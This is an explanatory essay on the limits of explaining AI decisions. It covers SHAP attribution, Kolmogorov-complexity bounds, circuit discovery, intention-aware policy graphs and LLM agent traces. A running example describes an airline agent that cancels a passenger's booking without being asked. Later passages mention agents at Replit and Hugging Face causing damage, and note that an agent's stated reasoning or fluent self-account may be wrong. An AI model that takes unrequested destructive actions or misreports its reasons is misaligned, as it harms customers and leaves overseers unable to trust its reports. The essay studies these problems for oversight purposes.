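The least favourable model may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the actual input sometimes did much better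 on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image result deserves less weight because each input tested was a single pixel, and few people want an explanation in terms of one pixel.

The theorem concerns whether someone can find the true account from attribution scores alone. Someone who can run the model may still find it another way. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question, then changing the input and observing what happens. This can take many runs. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in ten inputs can shift a smooth model's output by more than 1%. Roughly 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

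The airline's engineer has an easier question. The old note was either in the prompt or not, so there are no values between the baseline and the input where a function's slope could change. If the note is the only thing she varies, its attribution is the difference it made to the output. Attribution becomes difficult when several parts of the prompt contain the same information.

### Two copies of the same note

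Suppose the scaffold had saved the note "customer wants to cancel" twice, and either copy is enough to make the agent cancel. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so a method that removes one item at a time gives both copies a score of zero. SHAP gives each copy half the credit because it averages over the orders in which the copies could be added, and only the first one added changes the outcome. The SHAP scores wrongly suggest that deleting one copy would make the agent less likely to cancel.

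Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeated parts of a model's context should get no extra credit for its output. In their example, someone asks three people the way to a café. Two say to turn left, the third says to take the second right, and the person turns left. They argue that the first speaker should get the credit and the second, who only repeated the advice, almost none. Their formula scores each part of the context by how much information it adds about the output once the rest of the context is known. They prove that two exact copies both score zero, so the first speaker gets no credit either. They also claim that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the other parts unchanged, but that cannot be true when the added text is an exact copy, because the original's score drops to zero.

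This limit comes from giving each item only one number. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores fail even for very simple functions if a single group of inputs is correlated, and offers a positive result for methods that score inputs in groups. An explanation in words can also avoid the limit. "The agent cancelled because the prompt contained at least one copy of the note" is short and true, and the engineer can check it by deleting each copy in turn and then both.

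Models trained on the same data can also have different explanations. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generates 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and trains several kinds of model to predict them, all with low error. In the formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than late payments, with SHAP values of 25 and 24. One of the trained networks reverses the order, with values of 22.6 and 25.4. Li calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the relationships in the data. An explanation of an agent, however, has to match the process inside the agent, so both sets of SHAP values may be correct, each for its own model. The disagreement is a problem for someone who wants to learn about borrowers from a model. It does not prevent a lender from explaining its own model, but a lender that replaces its model cannot assume the old explanations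 still hold.

### Replacing the network with a simpler rule

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f and is simple enough for people to understand. The measure of simplicity is again Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of a function's shortest program. The central theorem is that if K(g) is clearly smaller than K(f), then g differs from f on at least one input. The proof is that if g matched f on every input, any program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). A perfect explanation always exists, but its shortest program is as long as the model's.

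That length can be much smaller than the size of the network. An enormous network that has learnt to add two numbers perfectly can be explained in three words, "it adds them". An LLM has learnt so many facts and patterns from its training text that a comparably short description is very unlikely, though no algorithm can calculate K in general to confirm this.

The theorem guarantees only one error. A rule that predicted the agent's choice correctly in every conversation except one would still count as imperfect, though it would be accurate enough for most airlines. Rao also claims, incorrectly, that if a function assigns "yes" or "no" at random to each possible input, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. An explanation could store 90% of the table and answer "no" to everything else, and it would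 be wrong on only about 5% of inputs. The proof does work for explanations less than about a sixth as long as the table. However, trained models are far from random, since training rewards them for picking up regularities.

Rao also constructs explanations for models whose output changes smoothly, by dividing the space of inputs into boxes and listing one output for each box in a table. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 boxes and ten inputs need 10 billion. This shows that a table of that size is enough, but not that every explanation must be that large. For example, a list of a thousand weights completely explains a model that adds up a thousand weighted inputs. Rao notes that real inputs often vary in far fewer ways than their number suggests, which shortens the table.

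Explanations of the model's behaviour near one input can be much shorter. The output hardly changes in a small enough neighbourhood, so a single number approximates it well. But this only tells the passenger that the agent would also have cancelled in almost identical conversations, not why it cancelled. Rao's definition requires an explanation to approximate the model's output, whereas the passenger wants to know a cause. "Because of the note" names a cause without approximating the output on any other prompt, so the theorem does not apply to it.

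The theorem does apply to a person's chances of understanding the agent's whole policy without error. In practice, the engineer can instead state where a simple rule holds and how often it fails. The engineer might report that the agent cancelled without being asked only when an old note mentioned cancelling, and that this rule fitted 98% of last month's conversations. But next month's conversations may be different. Li proves that if an explanation is systematically wrong in some region of inputs, a modest shift towards that region will expose the error. For example, if the explanation's extra loss in the region averages 0.5 and a fifth of all cases now come from there, its overall loss rises to at least 0.1 above the true model's, minus whatever small gap there was before. An error rate should therefore be reported with a date and a description of the conversations used to measure it.

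Rao concludes more broadly that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can understand, and negligible error at the same time. The proof uses the largest error on any possible input, so one prompt that no customer would ever send can make the error too large, even if the average error over real conversations is negligible. Rao's proposal for regulators allows for this because it sets the relevant inputs and the tolerable error separately for each purpose.

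### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

The engineer could look for the mechanism inside the network instead of imitating the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often search for a circuit, a part of the network that does a particular job, and for an algorithm that the circuit carries out. An explanation of this kind is a claim about what happens in the network, so it matters whether the evidence supports one such claim or many.

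*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learnt XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". A mechanistic explanation should establish which method the network uses, and where.

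They first deleted every possible combination of parts from the network. In 85 cases, the remaining circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

Next they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, using a test called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with those from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly at 159 different combinations of places in the network.

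The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These networks are tiny, and an explanation of XOR has to match only four distinct cases. Training the same network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that a model trained on many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can already reach distinct circuit descriptions of the same LLM behaviour, depending on their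 method of analysis.

These results concern whether someone can find the true mechanism using certain tests. One reply is to make the tests stricter. A circuit that computes XOR after researchers delete the rest of the network may not be the one that computes it in the intact network, so a good explanation should also account for the parts it leaves out. Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts does not help much, because in these experiments it did not single out one explanation. Another, more pragmatic reply is that if an explanation lets people predict and control the network, it may not matter that other explanations would too. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

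The engineer can also report only what all the surviving explanations share. Every account of the XOR network must imply that changing one input flips the output. Likewise, every correct account of the airline agent's internals must imply that removing the note changes the decision. She could confidently report that the note caused the decision while admitting that she doesn't know how the network processed it.

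### When any algorithm fits any network

Interchange interventions require a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this mapping can be as complicated as the researcher likes, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that for every output, each layer has some activations that produce it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The first two assumptions partly explain the result. If a layer's activations still identify the input, a mapping can work out the input and calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm uses. The researcher then appears to find that value in the network, although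 the mapping calculated it.

The experiments went further than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They took untrained language models with random weights and trained a flexible mapping between each model and a simple algorithm for the task. The algorithm passed the interchange test perfectly on examples that had not been used to train the mapping. The models could not do the task, so it would be absurd to explain them as carrying out the algorithm.

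Two observations by Sutter and colleagues make the result less discouraging. First, in a separate task about whether pairs of inputs match, one proposed algorithm scored about 50% even with the flexible mapping. They suspect that the mapping was too small, since the theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Second, simpler mappings became sufficient as a language model was trained. The linear mappings, which only rotate or reflect the activations, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The complexity of the mapping an algorithm needs is therefore evidence about the model.

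Most researchers allow only linear mappings, to which the theorem does not apply. This restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, but there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. A researcher who allows for those concepts needs another limit on the mapping, so that the mapping does not itself perform the computation credited to the network, and there is no agreed rule for choosing that limit. As with the XOR network, this casts doubt on a common test of whether the true mechanism has been found, but not on whether one exists.

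### The cost of searching

Even with a test that only the right circuit could pass, someone would still have to find that circuit. The XOR network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to keep some and delete the rest. Each additional connection doubles the number of combinations. With 100 connections there are more than 10³⁰, and an LLM has billions of connections.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for many versions of circuit discovery, no method is fast in every case unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false. The proofs cover simple feedforward networks, and many of the problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough. This bears directly on whether people can get an explanation of every action in an acceptable amount of time.

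Such proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to explain than the contrived ones on which a method fails. Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest questions about circuits that are tractable. Checking a proposed circuit against a fixed list of inputs takes little computation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Many questions about why an agent acted don't require a circuit at all. The engineer, for example, traced the cancellation to the note by reading a log and running the agent again.

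### Is advanced AI unexplainable?

Some people believe that no amount of computing power would make it possible to explain AI, and they may cite Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem is about properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever outputs the word "cancel". Rice proved that no single algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

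Rice's theorem has little bearing on explaining an LLM agent's actions. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people establish facts about particular programs all the time. It also depends on programs that may run for ever, whereas an LLM does a fixed amount of work for each token and accepts prompts of limited length. In principle, someone could settle any question about an LLM's outputs by trying every prompt, but this is impossible in practice because, with 100,000 possible tokens, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. The theorem would apply better to an agent with unlimited memory and time, but real scaffolds stop after a set number of steps. Even without such a limit, asking why an agent cancelled a booking yesterday is a question about one finished run, whereas the theorem concerns what a program would do on every input.

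In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a more careful case that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations. His argument, which resembles Rao's theorem, is that any account of a complex system short enough for a person to follow leaves something out.

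The weak point in Yampolskiy's argument is the step from "leaves something out" to "inaccurate", since the sentence about the note is incomplete but true. Rao's theorem would support his conclusion only if an explanation of one decision had to reproduce the model's behaviour on all inputs, and people who ask why a model made a decision rarely want that. The results on circuits don't support it either, since someone can be unsure of the mechanism but certain which part of the prompt changed the decision.

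Yampolskiy's claim, however, is only about some decisions, and it may well be right. Suppose an agent weighs 10,000 faint cues in a long conversation, of which 5,040 favour cancelling and 4,960 favour changing the date. Removing any one cue would not change the decision, and no small group of cues stands out. The engineer could truthfully report that slightly more of the cues favoured cancelling, and she could check this by counting them. But the passenger could do nothing with that answer, and it would not help anyone predict what the agent will do in the next conversation. No theorem shows how often LLM agents decide this way. That depends on what training has produced, and only experiments on actual agents can reveal it.

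## Models of an agent built from its observed behaviour

Someone who cannot look inside an agent, or would learn little by doing so, can watch it for a long time and build a simpler model from what it does. A person can read such a model even when the agent is a neural network. One such model is the policy graph, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues extended to explain an action by the goal it serves. Montese has since built on their method.

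### From recorded steps to a graph

The observer starts with a record of the agent's surroundings and actions at every step of many runs. Raw states rarely repeat exactly, so a program called a discretiser reduces each one to a few true-or-false descriptions, or predicates, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty". Two moments count as the same state if the same predicates are true at both.

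The observer then estimates the probabilities by counting. If a cleaning robot was in the hall 100 times and set off for its dock on 60 of those occasions, the estimate of P(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, is 0.6. The share of those 60 departures that ended at the dock gives the estimate of P(s′|a, s), the probability that the action leads to the next state s′. The observer also records P(s), how often the robot was in each state. The result can be drawn as a graph, with states as points and the arrows between them labelled with the probabilities.

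The method requires no access to the agent's code, weights or reward function. Every number can be traced to particular recorded moments, so a sceptic can look them up. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) report in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, a longer paper on the method, that researchers have also used such graphs to control agents directly, picking each action with the probability in the graph. These agents behaved comparably to the originals. This is a useful check, because an agent controlled by a graph that had lost something important would probably perform badly.

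Earlier policy graphs could explain an action only by the state in which the agent took it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare this to saying that a chef put a pot on the hob because the pot was full of water and the hob was free. That may be true, but a chef would say that they wanted pasta carbonara.

### Desires and intentions

To get answers like the chef's, the observer has to suggest some goals. Each suggested goal, called a desire d, is a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a set of states and a_d is an action. The agent fulfils the desire when it performs a_d in one of those states. For the cleaning robot, S_d could be the set of all states in which it is at the dock, and a_d could be docking.

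The agent's intention to fulfil d from state s, written I_d(s), is the probability that it will go on to do so:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path),

where the sum covers every path from s to a state in S_d. The probability of a path is the product of P(a|s) and P(s′|a, s) over its steps. A path ends once the agent has fulfilled the desire, since otherwise the sum would count how many times the agent fulfils it.

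Suppose the graph of the cleaning robot looks like this:

- At the dock, it docks with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves for good.
- From the kitchen, it reaches the dock with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves for good.
- From the hall, it goes to the dock with probability 0.6 and to the kitchen with probability 0.4.

The easiest way to find the intentions is to work backwards, as the published algorithm does. At the dock the intention to dock is 0.9. In the kitchen it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The hall has two routes, one direct and one through the kitchen, so the intention there is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.72. In a graph with loops, the algorithm stops following a route once its contribution falls below a small chosen number.

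A probability of 0.45 makes it hard to justify saying that the robot intends to dock. The person who wants the explanation therefore sets a commitment threshold C and ignores any intention whose probability is below it. With C = 0.5, they attribute to the robot an intention to dock when it is in the hall or at the dock, but not when it is in the kitchen.

The observer can now answer three kinds of question. To say what the robot intends to do in the hall, the observer lists every desire whose intention reaches C, which here means docking, at 0.72. To explain why the robot went from the hall to the dock, the observer points out that the move raised the intention from 0.72 to 0.9. A move to the kitchen lowers the intention to 0.45, so the desire to dock cannot explain it. Comparing the two moves also explains why the robot went to the dock rather than the kitchen. To explain how the robot will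 dock, the observer finds a route in the graph. One version of the algorithm picks the most favourable outcome at every step, and another draws outcomes at random so that the answer includes routes that fail.

If no intention reaches the threshold, the method returns no answer, which might annoy a passenger but is better than an invented reason.

The answers to "why" depend on whether an action raises the intention in a state, which is an average over what the agent usually does there. An action can raise it only if it does better than the agent's other habits. If a robot always drove straight to the dock and always docked, its intention would be 1 everywhere, and no move could raise it. The published test can still return an answer in this case because it also accepts an action that leaves the intention unchanged. However, the size of the increase is least informative about the actions that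 the agent performs most consistently.

### Two scores that pull apart

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability as the share of time in which the observer can attribute an intention to the agent. They measure reliability as the average probability, over that time, that the agent will fulfil the attributed intention.

Suppose the observer records 100 runs of the cleaning robot, all starting in the hall. The robot is in the hall 100 times, in the kitchen 40 times and at the dock 80 times (60 directly from the hall and 20 from the kitchen). Ignoring what it does after it has left, the scores depend on C as follows.

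| Threshold C | Where the observer attributes the intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Hall, kitchen and dock | 100% | 74% |
| 0.5 | Hall and dock | 82% | 80% |
| 0.8 | Dock only | 36% | 90% |

With a low threshold C, all of the behaviour gets an explanation, but the explanations are often wrong about what happens next. Raising C makes them more reliable, though a high value leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. Even a perfectly rational agent will not reach 100% reliability in a world with chance events, because some of its plans will fail. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the person who receives the explanation choose C, which is sensible because a regulator may want more certainty than a curious customer.

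The reliability score measures how often an attributed goal comes about, using the same counts that produced the graph. It does not test whether the agent acted in order to achieve that goal. For example, every trip to the dock wears down the robot's wheels, but the wear is only a side effect.

The scores are also estimates. The robot's 0.5 chance of reaching the dock from the kitchen is estimated from only 40 visits, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.65. The intention in the kitchen could then be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.59, so the observer cannot be sure whether it is above or below C = 0.5.

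### Two cooks and a pot of soup

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked-AI, a simplified video game in which two agents make onion soup. An agent carries three onions to a pot one at a time, waits 20 ticks of the game clock, scoops the soup into a dish and delivers it. The agents share the points, which they earn only for deliveries. The researchers used a cramped kitchen called Simple and a divided one called Random 0, where the agents have to pass items over a counter.

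The researchers compared three pairs of agents. The first pair had learnt the game together by reinforcement learning. In the second, a reinforcement learner had trained with a partner that imitated recorded human players. The third, a baseline, paired a trained agent with one that moved at random. Their average scores were 388, 251 and 22 in Simple, and 395, 108 and 8 in Random 0. The researchers stopped the training before the agents played optimally, so the test included some erratic behaviour.

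They then built a graph for each agent from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps. The predicates described what the agent and its partner were holding, the state of each pot, the direction of each useful object and the partner's position. The suggested desires were to put the first onion in an empty pot, to add an onion to a pot already in use, and to serve soup. They set C to 0.5 and reported that the resulting reliability was above 80%.

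In Simple, the graphs showed a division of labour that nobody had programmed. In the pair that had trained together, one agent only cooked and the other only served. The pair with the human-like partner usually divided the work the same way, but its cook occasionally served. This is a good result for the method, because a one-sentence description covers thousands of steps and anyone can check it by watching a few games.

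The method also produced explanations of single moments. In one example, the reinforcement learner with the human-like partner stands in front of a pot of finished soup, holding a dish. Its intention to serve is 0.505, and scooping up the soup raises that by 0.08. The most favourable plan is to scoop the soup, go right, go down and deliver it. This explanation is clear enough, but the method would not have produced it with a threshold of 0.51.

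The proposed explanation for the low intention is that the partner was close to the dishes and might have been fetching one. When the partner holds a dish and cannot get any soup, it stops cooking, so the agent often leaves the serving to the partner. The counts show that the agent goes on to serve only about half the time. The explanation for this is a reasonable guess, and testing it would require putting the partner elsewhere in the kitchen.

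The divided kitchen was harder to interpret. The learner with the human-like partner spent 80% of its time waiting for onions, so it had no intention for most of the game. Its partner, and one of the agents that had trained together, had no intention at any point. These two agents could not reach a pot or the serving area from their side of the counter, so they could not fulfil any of the three desires. The pair that trained together scored 395 in a kitchen where neither agent could succeed alone, so the agent with no intentions must have been passing things over the counter to the other one, which was not among the listed desires.

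The study had no human participants, so the interpretability score counts the moments that have an explanation and does not show that people understood any of the explanations.

### Real traffic

Overcooked has fixed rules and few objects. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to nuScenes, a dataset of recordings from real city streets. They explained the vehicle's general driving behaviour and its individual decisions, and argue that these explanations can help assess whether a vehicle complies with the law.

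Montese gives examples of the desires they used, such as stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross. A low intention to stop in a state where the law requires it suggests that the vehicle ignores stop signs. In her example of the car that brakes hard, the explanation might be that the car had a high intention to avoid collisions and that stopping served this intention.

People drove the cars in the nuScenes recordings, so the graphs describe human drivers. This shows how little the method assumes about what is inside the agent. It also means the study did not test whether the method finds an artificial driver's true reasons, which might differ from a human's even where the driving looks the same.

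### Choosing the states and the goals

The formula for intention assumes the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. Whether this holds depends on the discretiser. Suppose the cleaning robot always goes from the hall to the dock when its battery is low and to the kitchen otherwise, and its battery was low on 60% of its visits to the hall. If the battery makes no difference to its later moves, its intention to dock is 0.9 when the battery is low and 0.45 when it isn't. An observer who has no predicate for the battery gets 0.72, which is wrong in both cases. The observer therefore attributes an intention to dock to a robot with a full battery on its way to clean the kitchen.

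The missing fact may also be about the past. A robot that returns to its dock only after cleaning every room behaves differently in the same hall at different times, and the model can't account for the difference unless one of its predicates records which rooms are clean.

Adding predicates solves this problem but spreads the same observations over more states, and estimates based on two or three visits to a state are almost worthless. The predicates for Simple allow nearly 4 million combinations, although most of them can never occur because the positions of the objects depend on one another. The researchers recorded at most 600,000 steps. The graph also contains no information about actions that the agent never took during those steps.

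An algorithm can choose the predicates by looking for differences in how the agent acts. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that these predicates may then need explaining themselves. They give the example of "sugar high", which depends on a cut-off that the algorithm picked and that may mean nothing to a doctor.

A person also supplies the desires. People can understand the explanations because they suggested the goals themselves, but many goals fit any one behaviour, and the method compares only those on the list. The longer paper recommends that the observer repeatedly look for stretches of behaviour without an attributed intention and add a desire that might explain them. Someone who does this often enough will find a goal for almost any behaviour, so the final list should be tested on runs that weren't used to choose it.

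The AAMAS paper claims that adding desires would make more of the behaviour interpretable without affecting reliability. This is true of the scores for the desires already on the list, but not necessarily of the combined score, which uses the highest intention in each state. For example, if the cleaning robot's observer added a desire with an intention of 0.55 in the kitchen and zero elsewhere, interpretability at C = 0.5 would rise from 82% to 100%, while reliability would fall from 80% to about 75%.

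The method covers only desires to do something or bring something about. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave goals of keeping something true to future work. Regulators often ask about goals of this kind, for example whether the airline's agent keeps to a rule against cancelling tickets without permission.

### Wanting and being able

Montese points out that an intention value depends on both the agent's choices and how its surroundings behave. A high value may therefore mean that the agent intends to reach the goal, that the goal is easy to reach, or both.

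For example, the cleaning robot's intention of 0.45 in the kitchen could have different causes. The robot may always head for the dock but find the kitchen door shut half the time. Or the door may always be open, with the robot heading for the dock on half of its visits and wandering off on the others. The robot seems determined in the first case and indifferent in the second, but its intention value is the same in both.

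Montese's remedy, still in progress, is to compute a potential intention, the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to pursue the goal. Suppose each robot can always choose whether to leave the dock. The robot with the shut door could reach at most 0.5, so its 0.45 is close to the maximum. The robot with the open door could reach 1, so its 0.45 is less than half the maximum. Comparing each robot's value with its maximum separates the two cases, provided that the graph contains the better actions, which means the robot must have been observed taking them at least occasionally.

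Potential intention does not cover goals that an agent pursues but never achieves. If the door is always shut and the robot bumps against it all night, its intention and potential intention to dock are both 0, yet a person watching would say it was trying to get to the dock. People explain an agent's actions by what it believes it can achieve, but the graph contains only the outcomes it reached.

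Agents also pursue several goals at once. The braking car in Montese's example intends both to change lanes and to stay safe, until the other vehicle makes it impossible to do both. A good explanation would mention that safety took priority. Montese says that no existing method in explainable agency answers questions about several intentions together, and she plans to map which goals help, hinder or have no effect on one another.

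### The ladder of intentions

An answer such as "to stay safe" invites the question of why safety came first, and then of who decided that it should. The ladder of intentions is a framework for sorting such questions. As Montese describes it, each level contains the causes of the level below:

- At the lowest level is the action. People ask why the agent chose it, and why the agent believed it would serve its plan or policy.
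- Above it is the policy. People ask why the agent was following it, and why the agent believed it would fulfil its desires.
- Next comes the choice among desires. People ask why the agent formed this intention rather than another, and why it believed that this suited its priorities.
- At the top are the designer's aims. People ask what the agent was for.

The passenger's question about her flight mostly concerns the lower levels, and the regulator's question about permission concerns the top one. Policy graphs are mainly used to answer questions about the policy without looking inside the agent, and they work for any agent whose behaviour someone can record. An agent's own structure may also contain the answers, to an extent that depends on how its designers built it.

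A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as separate pieces of data. A programmer might give an airline's BDI agent the plan "if the passenger wants another date and the fee is under $200, change the date". When the agent acts, an engineer can see which belief matched the condition, which goal the plan served and which step came next.

A simple reinforcement learner may store only a table of values. Going up from a certain square might have a value of 0.7, and the agent goes up because every other move has a lower value. This value summarises all the reward the agent can expect later but does not record where that reward comes from. An engineer can trace the value to the learning algorithm and the agent's past experience, but not to a goal inside the agent.

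Voyager, released in 2023, plays the computer game Minecraft by having an LLM write programs. The LLM proposes a task, such as making a pickaxe, and writes code to carry it out. The scaffold runs the code and returns any error messages, and the LLM revises the program until it works. Voyager keeps the successful programs in a library for later use.

| Question | BDI agent | Simple reinforcement learner | Voyager |
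|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | The next step of a plan, and the beliefs that matched its condition | This action had the highest learnt value | A line in a program that anyone can read |
| Why this plan or policy? | A written rule that links the plan to a goal | Training raised the values of actions that led to reward | The task and the error messages, but no rule that leads from them to the program |
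| Why this goal and not another? | Written priorities, if the programmers included any | Usually no answer, because training used a single reward | A proposal from the LLM, with no rule behind it that anyone can read |
| What was the designer's aim? | The goals and plans themselves | The reward function, which the agent need not contain | The instructions in the prompt |

The BDI agent does best at the two middle levels because people can read both its goals and the rules that connect them to plans. Voyager has readable text at every level, but the LLM makes the connections between levels, so an engineer can see the task and the program and still not know why that task led to that program.

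The label "BDI" doesn't guarantee that an agent's behaviour can be fully explained. If the agent gets the belief "the road is clear" from a neural network that analyses camera images, the explanation doesn't cover why the network produced that belief. Likewise, the rule about the $200 fee doesn't include the programmer's reason for choosing $200.

### What changes with a language model inside

A policy graph requires only recorded behaviour, so in principle an engineer can build one for the airline's LLM agent. The first obstacle is that the agent's state is the whole text so far, and a conversation almost never recurs word for word. If the engineer treated each text as a separate state, the agent would visit each state once, and every probability in the graph would be 0 or 1. The graph would then only list past conversations, and each cancellation would look as if it had been certain.

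The engineer therefore needs predicates, and it is hard to know which facts in a long prompt matter. Suppose passengers asked for a new date in 1,000 conversations, and 50 of the prompts contained the old note "customer wants to cancel". The agent cancelled in those 50 and changed the date in the other 950. Without a predicate for the note, the intention to change the date is 0.95 in every conversation and the intention to cancel is 0.05. The engineer would attribute an intention to change the date even to the agent that cancelled, and she could not use the method to tell the passenger why it did so.

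If the engineer adds a predicate for the note, the intention to cancel becomes 1 in the 50 conversations and 0 in the rest. But she would have to suspect the note already to think of that predicate. The 50 unexplained cancellations could at most show her where to look. Once she suspects the note, she can use the graph to confirm her suspicion across many conversations. She could also ask another LLM to read the conversations and suggest predicates, but the numbers would then depend on that model's reading as well as on recorded facts.

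An LLM agent's goals are also less stable than those of a reinforcement learner, which usually keeps the reward its designers chose for training. An airline can give its LLM agent a new goal by editing a sentence in the prompt. If it does so, or if the supplier replaces the model, the old counts no longer describe the agent. But the engineer can use the goals written in the prompt as a good first list of desires to test.

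The two kinds of agent also differ in how their plans relate to their actions. A BDI agent's software carries out the stored plan, so the recorded plan is the one that produced the actions. An LLM agent's plan is usually prose, and an ordinary scaffold does not force the next tool call to match it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the stated reasoning of such agents may not cause their output, and there is now a good deal of experimental evidence on this question.

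Montese, Alvarez-Napagao and Gimenez-Abalos take up these problems in a 2026 paper, which answers the first of the two questions in Montese's doctoral abstract. They argue that an LLM component affects how reliable an agent's explanations can be, and that some design choices limit which why-questions anyone can answer reliably. They support this with an analysis of agent architectures and an empirical illustration. According to their abstract, current methods consistently fall short of what people need from an explanation, and heavy reliance on LLMs is "polluting" the field's definition of explanation. They worry that this may undermine trust, and they propose what explanations of LLM agents should provide for people. Part of their complaint is about researchers using LLMs to narrate other agents' behaviour, rather than to choose an agent's actions.

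The architectural argument is persuasive but limited. If the link between a goal and a plan lies inside an LLM, nobody can tell from the agent's structure why it chose that plan, whereas they could with a BDI agent. An illustration can show that this happens, but not how often it matters in practice. The argument also doesn't apply to the engineer's log search and rerun, which don't require a readable rule inside the model.

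If design choices limit which questions about an agent can be answered, better choices should make more of them answerable. The airline could require the agent to record its goal in a field, choosing from options such as "change the date" and "cancel the trip". It could also write ordinary code that blocks any cancellation the passenger has not confirmed. An engineer could then show exactly why a cancellation went through. The model's choice of what to write in the field would still be a learnt step with no readable rule, but a wrong choice alone could no longer cancel a booking.

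### More to read than before

LLM agents are in one respect easier to explain than earlier learnt agents. A reinforcement learner that steers a car leaves a record of camera images, steering angles and perhaps some values. The airline's agent leaves instructions, notes, written reasoning, named functions with their inputs, and results, all of which the engineer can read without special training, so there is something to examine on every level of the ladder.

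The survey *From Models to Systems* (2026) argues that explanations should make use of this and cover which tools an agent used, how it used them and how the results influenced its behaviour. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and proposes that the models themselves should help people understand them, somewhat as a teacher would. This could make explanations much easier to follow, but it would not make them true. A model's fluent but wrong account of its own behaviour would be worse than a table of numbers, because it would be more persuasive.

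Tool calls are the most useful part of the record for a policy graph, because they have a fixed format and do what they appear to do. If an agent has a dozen tools, its last call can only be to one of a dozen functions, so a few hundred conversations are enough to show what it usually does next. Such a graph would be too coarse to explain the passenger's cancellation, but it would show that the agent sometimes cancels after reading the fare rules without messaging the passenger in between, which is close to what the regulator wants to know.

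The agent's written reasoning can supply a predicate that the graph lacks. If the agent writes "she has said before that she wants to cancel" in one of the 50 conversations, the engineer doesn't have to guess the missing predicate. She doesn't have to trust the sentence either, because she can add the predicate, recount the conversations and check whether cancellations are more common when it holds.

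## Records of agent runs and incident investigations

The airline's engineer found the old note by reading a log and confirmed that it mattered by running the agent again. Investigators often have only the log. A trace, the record of one run, can show what an agent did and in what order, down to the exact inputs of a tool call, but it is weaker evidence of why the model chose those actions. Researchers have measured parts of this gap on benchmarks. Two incidents in which agents caused damage, one involving Replit in 2025 and one involving Hugging Face in 2026, show how the gap affects investigations.

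### What a trace contains

A full trace should record all the text that passed between the airline's model and its scaffold. It should also record the model's version and sampling settings, because nobody can repeat the run without these.

The log still omits much of what caused the cancellation. The network's internal values take up far more space than the text, so companies rarely keep them. Unless the engineer also stored the probabilities of the actions the model did not take, the log looks the same whether the model gave cancelling a 99% or a 51% chance. The log does not cover the training that set the model's weights. It starts with the run, so it contains the old note but not the earlier conversation about refunds. The engineer needs an older log to discover that the note was wrong.

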